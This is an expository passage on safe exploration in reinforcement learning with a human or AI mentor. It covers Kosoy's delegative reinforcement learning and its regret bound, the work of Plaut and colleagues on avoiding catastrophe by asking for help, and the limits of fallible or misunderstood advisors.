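Mentee probably avoided traps largely because of its prior, which gave each tile equal chances of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A trap reduces reward by 30 per step forever, so stepping onto an unknown tile risks an expected loss of 7.5 per step for a possible gain of about 0.19. An agent that maximises expected reward therefore has good reason to stay off unknown tiles. Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so it can't infer that a tile is dangerous from the mentor avoiding it. If its prior had underrated the risk of traps, it could have walked into one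 between consultations.

### Delegation with a regret bound

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent use an advisor's behaviour as evidence of what is safe. At each step, the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to the advisor. When it delegates, it observes the advisor's action and the next state. The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a known reward for each state. The agent has N equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor.

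Kosoy calls an advisor ε-sane if, in every state, it never takes an action that lowers the value attainable in the long run and has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal for all sufficiently patient agents. Such an advisor can be very inefficient. In a bandit, where no action does lasting harm, even an advisor that picks arms at random is ε-sane for a small enough ε.

The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling in blocks of T steps:

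1. At the start of a block, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs.
2. At each step, it looks up the best action under that hypothesis. If any remaining hypothesis says the advisor would never take this action, the agent delegates. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and discards every hypothesis whose probability has dropped below a threshold η.

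If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it takes only actions that pass the same test until the block ends, and delegates to the advisor when no action passes. As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, the advisor might really take any action that passes the test, so no such action can lead into a trap.

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. Of two other actions, one always gives 1 and the other leads to reward 0 forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The advisor plays the safe action 90% of the time and the good one 10% of the time. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, the best action under it is one the advisor would never take under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates. It learns nothing when the advisor plays the safe action, but the first time the advisor plays the good one, the agent learns which hypothesis is true. This takes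 ten delegations on average, nine of which earn 1/2 instead of 1, for an expected loss of 4.5 units of reward. An agent that always delegated would lose 0.45 per step on average, forever.

The threshold η lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could force the agent to delegate. However, the threshold may also cause the agent to discard the true hypothesis. With N hypotheses, this happens with probability at most η(N−1), which is 9% for N = 10 and η = 0.01.

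The threshold also limits how often the agent needs help. When the agent delegates because a planned action fails the test, the drawn hypothesis has probability at least η, and under it the advisor takes that action with probability above ε. Hypotheses under which the advisor never takes the action also have probability at least η, so watching the advisor gives the agent information of order ηε on average. With N hypotheses, the agent has only ln N nats to learn in total, so the expected number of delegations is of order ln N/(ηε). For ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2,300 delegations, up to a constant factor.

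### The terms of the bound

For a discount factor γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proves that the agent's normalised regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C · [ ηN + t̄/T + √((1−γ)T ln N/η) + ((1−γ)T ln N/η²) · (1/ε + K) ].

Here K is the number of actions and C is a universal constant. t̄ measures how much harm a recoverable mistake can do, averaged over the hypotheses. One such mistake lowers the normalised value by roughly (1−γ)t̄.

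| Term | Source of the loss |
|---|---|
| ηN | The agent may discard the true hypothesis |
| t̄/T | The agent changes plans after each block, possibly in a poor but recoverable state |
| √((1−γ)T ln N/η) | The agent follows wrong hypotheses until the evidence counts against them |
| ((1−γ)T ln N/η²)(1/ε + K) | The advisor may act poorly, and one delegation can disrupt a whole block |

Longer blocks reduce the t̄/T term but increase the last two, and a lower threshold reduces ηN but also increases the last two. If η shrinks in proportion to (1−γ)^(1/4) and T grows in proportion to (1−γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink like (1−γ)^(1/4). For a suitable choice of this kind, the regret under every single hypothesis is below

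C · [ N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + K) · (t̄ + 1) ]^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(1/4).

The regret therefore tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, so with a sane advisor the agent can learn a class that it could not learn alone. Making the horizon 1/(1−γ) sixteen times longer halves the bound on regret and roughly doubles the number of delegations. The bound is loose, though. With ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 10 and C = 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only for horizons longer than 3.5 trillion steps. The designer must also fix γ in advance, because η and T depend on it.

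### What each guarantee leaves out

In the example with three actions, the advisor's policy is worth 0.55 per step. Mentee's theorem guarantees no more than that, while Kosoy's guarantees a value close to 1 for a patient agent. Her agent can surpass the advisor because, in every state, the advisor sometimes takes the best action. Her agent also delegates immediately in the choice between A and B if, under both hypotheses, the advisor never takes the fatal action.

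Mentee needs much weaker assumptions about the environment than Kosoy's agent. It considers all computable environments, while Kosoy's agent needs a short list of finite ones that pairs the true environment with a correct description of the advisor. Cohen and colleagues explain that they can't copy her approach because it relies on what the advisor does in a particular state, and in their setting the agent never faces the same history twice. The drawback of this generality is that Mentee's guarantee includes no rate of convergence and no protection against an early disaster.

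### Recognising unfamiliar situations

An agent that never sees the same situation twice can still learn from similar ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build a theory on this idea without Bayesian inference, which they consider intractable in complex environments. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. Each action has some probability, never shown to the agent, of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of surviving all T rounds.

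A small average risk isn't enough. An agent that takes a 1% risk in just 1,000 of a million rounds has a 0.004% chance of surviving. The total regret, meaning the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, therefore has to tend to 0 as T grows. The number of questions divided by T must also tend to 0.

The main assumption, "local generalization", limits the risk of reusing the mentor's action from one situation in another. If the two situations are distance d apart, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L · d, where L is a constant, from what it would be with the mentor's action for the current situation. With L = 1, reusing an action from a situation 0.001 away adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

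This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk of death that rises from 0 at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in its middle. Which action is safe varies independently between sections. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time, so its chance of survival is about 0.001%, even though the mentor is always safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's questions are a vanishing share of T, its worst-case regret tends to 1.

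The agent therefore also has to know a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. One example is the class of threshold policies, such as braking whenever the distance to an obstacle is below some fixed number. If an adversary could pick exact situations, it could always choose one where the thresholds that still fit the mentor's past actions disagree. The theory either limits the class further, to one with finite "Littlestone dimension", a measure of the class's complexity, or requires the situations to be partly random. If they are partly random, the class only needs a finite "VC dimension", which is a weaker requirement that threshold policies meet.

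### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper left open whether such an agent could also earn high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions. Plaut and colleagues answered this in 2025 for processes with infinitely many states. They measure regret from the first step, against the mentor rather than the best policy.

Their agent keeps weights on candidate policies and uses them to propose an action. It then checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a recorded situation within distance δ of the current one. If not, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also asks at occasional random times to improve its weights, which keep the number of mistakes low. The distance check limits the harm from each mistake.

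If each situation is a single number, L = 1 and T is 100 million, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds give about a million questions and about 100 mistakes with δ = 0.0001. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total added risk is at most 0.01. Plaut and colleagues show that this total also limits how far the agent's states can drift from those the mentor would have reached. A drift of 0.01 reduces reward by at most 0.01 per step, or a million units over the whole period. Both the regret and the number of questions are then about 1% of T.

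The exponent gets much worse when a situation takes more numbers to describe. With n numbers, regret and questions both grow like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

For n = 10, reducing the average regret to 1% takes on the order of 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, because the agent has to ask questions across the whole space of situations. They expect an initial set of recorded data could help considerably.

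They believe this is the first guarantee of vanishing average regret for such processes with infinitely many states. It is weaker than Kosoy's in one respect, because the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. But the agent doesn't need a list of possible environments and never has to observe its rewards.

### When the helper is wrong or misunderstood

All these guarantees depend on a helper for safety, and a helper can make mistakes. Kosoy's theorem assumes the advisor has zero chance of taking a fatal action. Her agent checks only whether the advisor might take an action, not how often. If an advisor took a fatal action by mistake once in a million steps, and every remaining hypothesis allowed for that mistake, the agent would treat the action as safe and might take it at the first opportunity.

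Kosoy defends using an advisor on the grounds that no agent can avoid traps without prior knowledge. For any task that a person can do, somebody already has that knowledge, but it is difficult to pass on because much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. She therefore finds it attractive to involve a person in the learning. Cohen and colleagues answer that it would be pointless to leave exploration to a mentor one didn't trust, and that the choice of mentor depends on the danger, with a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. The mentor could also be an existing AI system that is safe but not very good at the task.

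The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues bounds only the risk that the agent adds to the mentor's, so the mentor can be fallible. If the mentor has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole period and the regret is 0.01, the agent's chance is 3%. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

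A person could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is the better solution if the person can recognise the danger in time, because it interferes less with the agent. But they believe that in complex environments, people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. A mentor might therefore fail to recognise such a sequence as dangerous when the agent proposes it.

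Good advice can also mislead an agent that applies it in the wrong place. Plaut and colleagues use the example of spots on an X-ray, where a spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat the two as alike. They argue that a better description of the situation would place these cases far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to measure how far a new case is from earlier ones, not the description itself. The difficulty then lies in measuring that distance, which their theorem assumes the agent can do perfectly. They acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem.

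In some settings, a mentor can help after the agent makes a mistake. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents in simulated control tasks to avoid states they couldn't leave unaided, and to request help if they entered one. For example, a robot arm that has pushed an object off a table can't retrieve it, but a person can put it back. A surgical robot's mistake may be irreversible, so its mentor has to give the right advice before the robot acts.

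Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't yet cover such learning, which would work only when a milder harm comes before the catastrophe.
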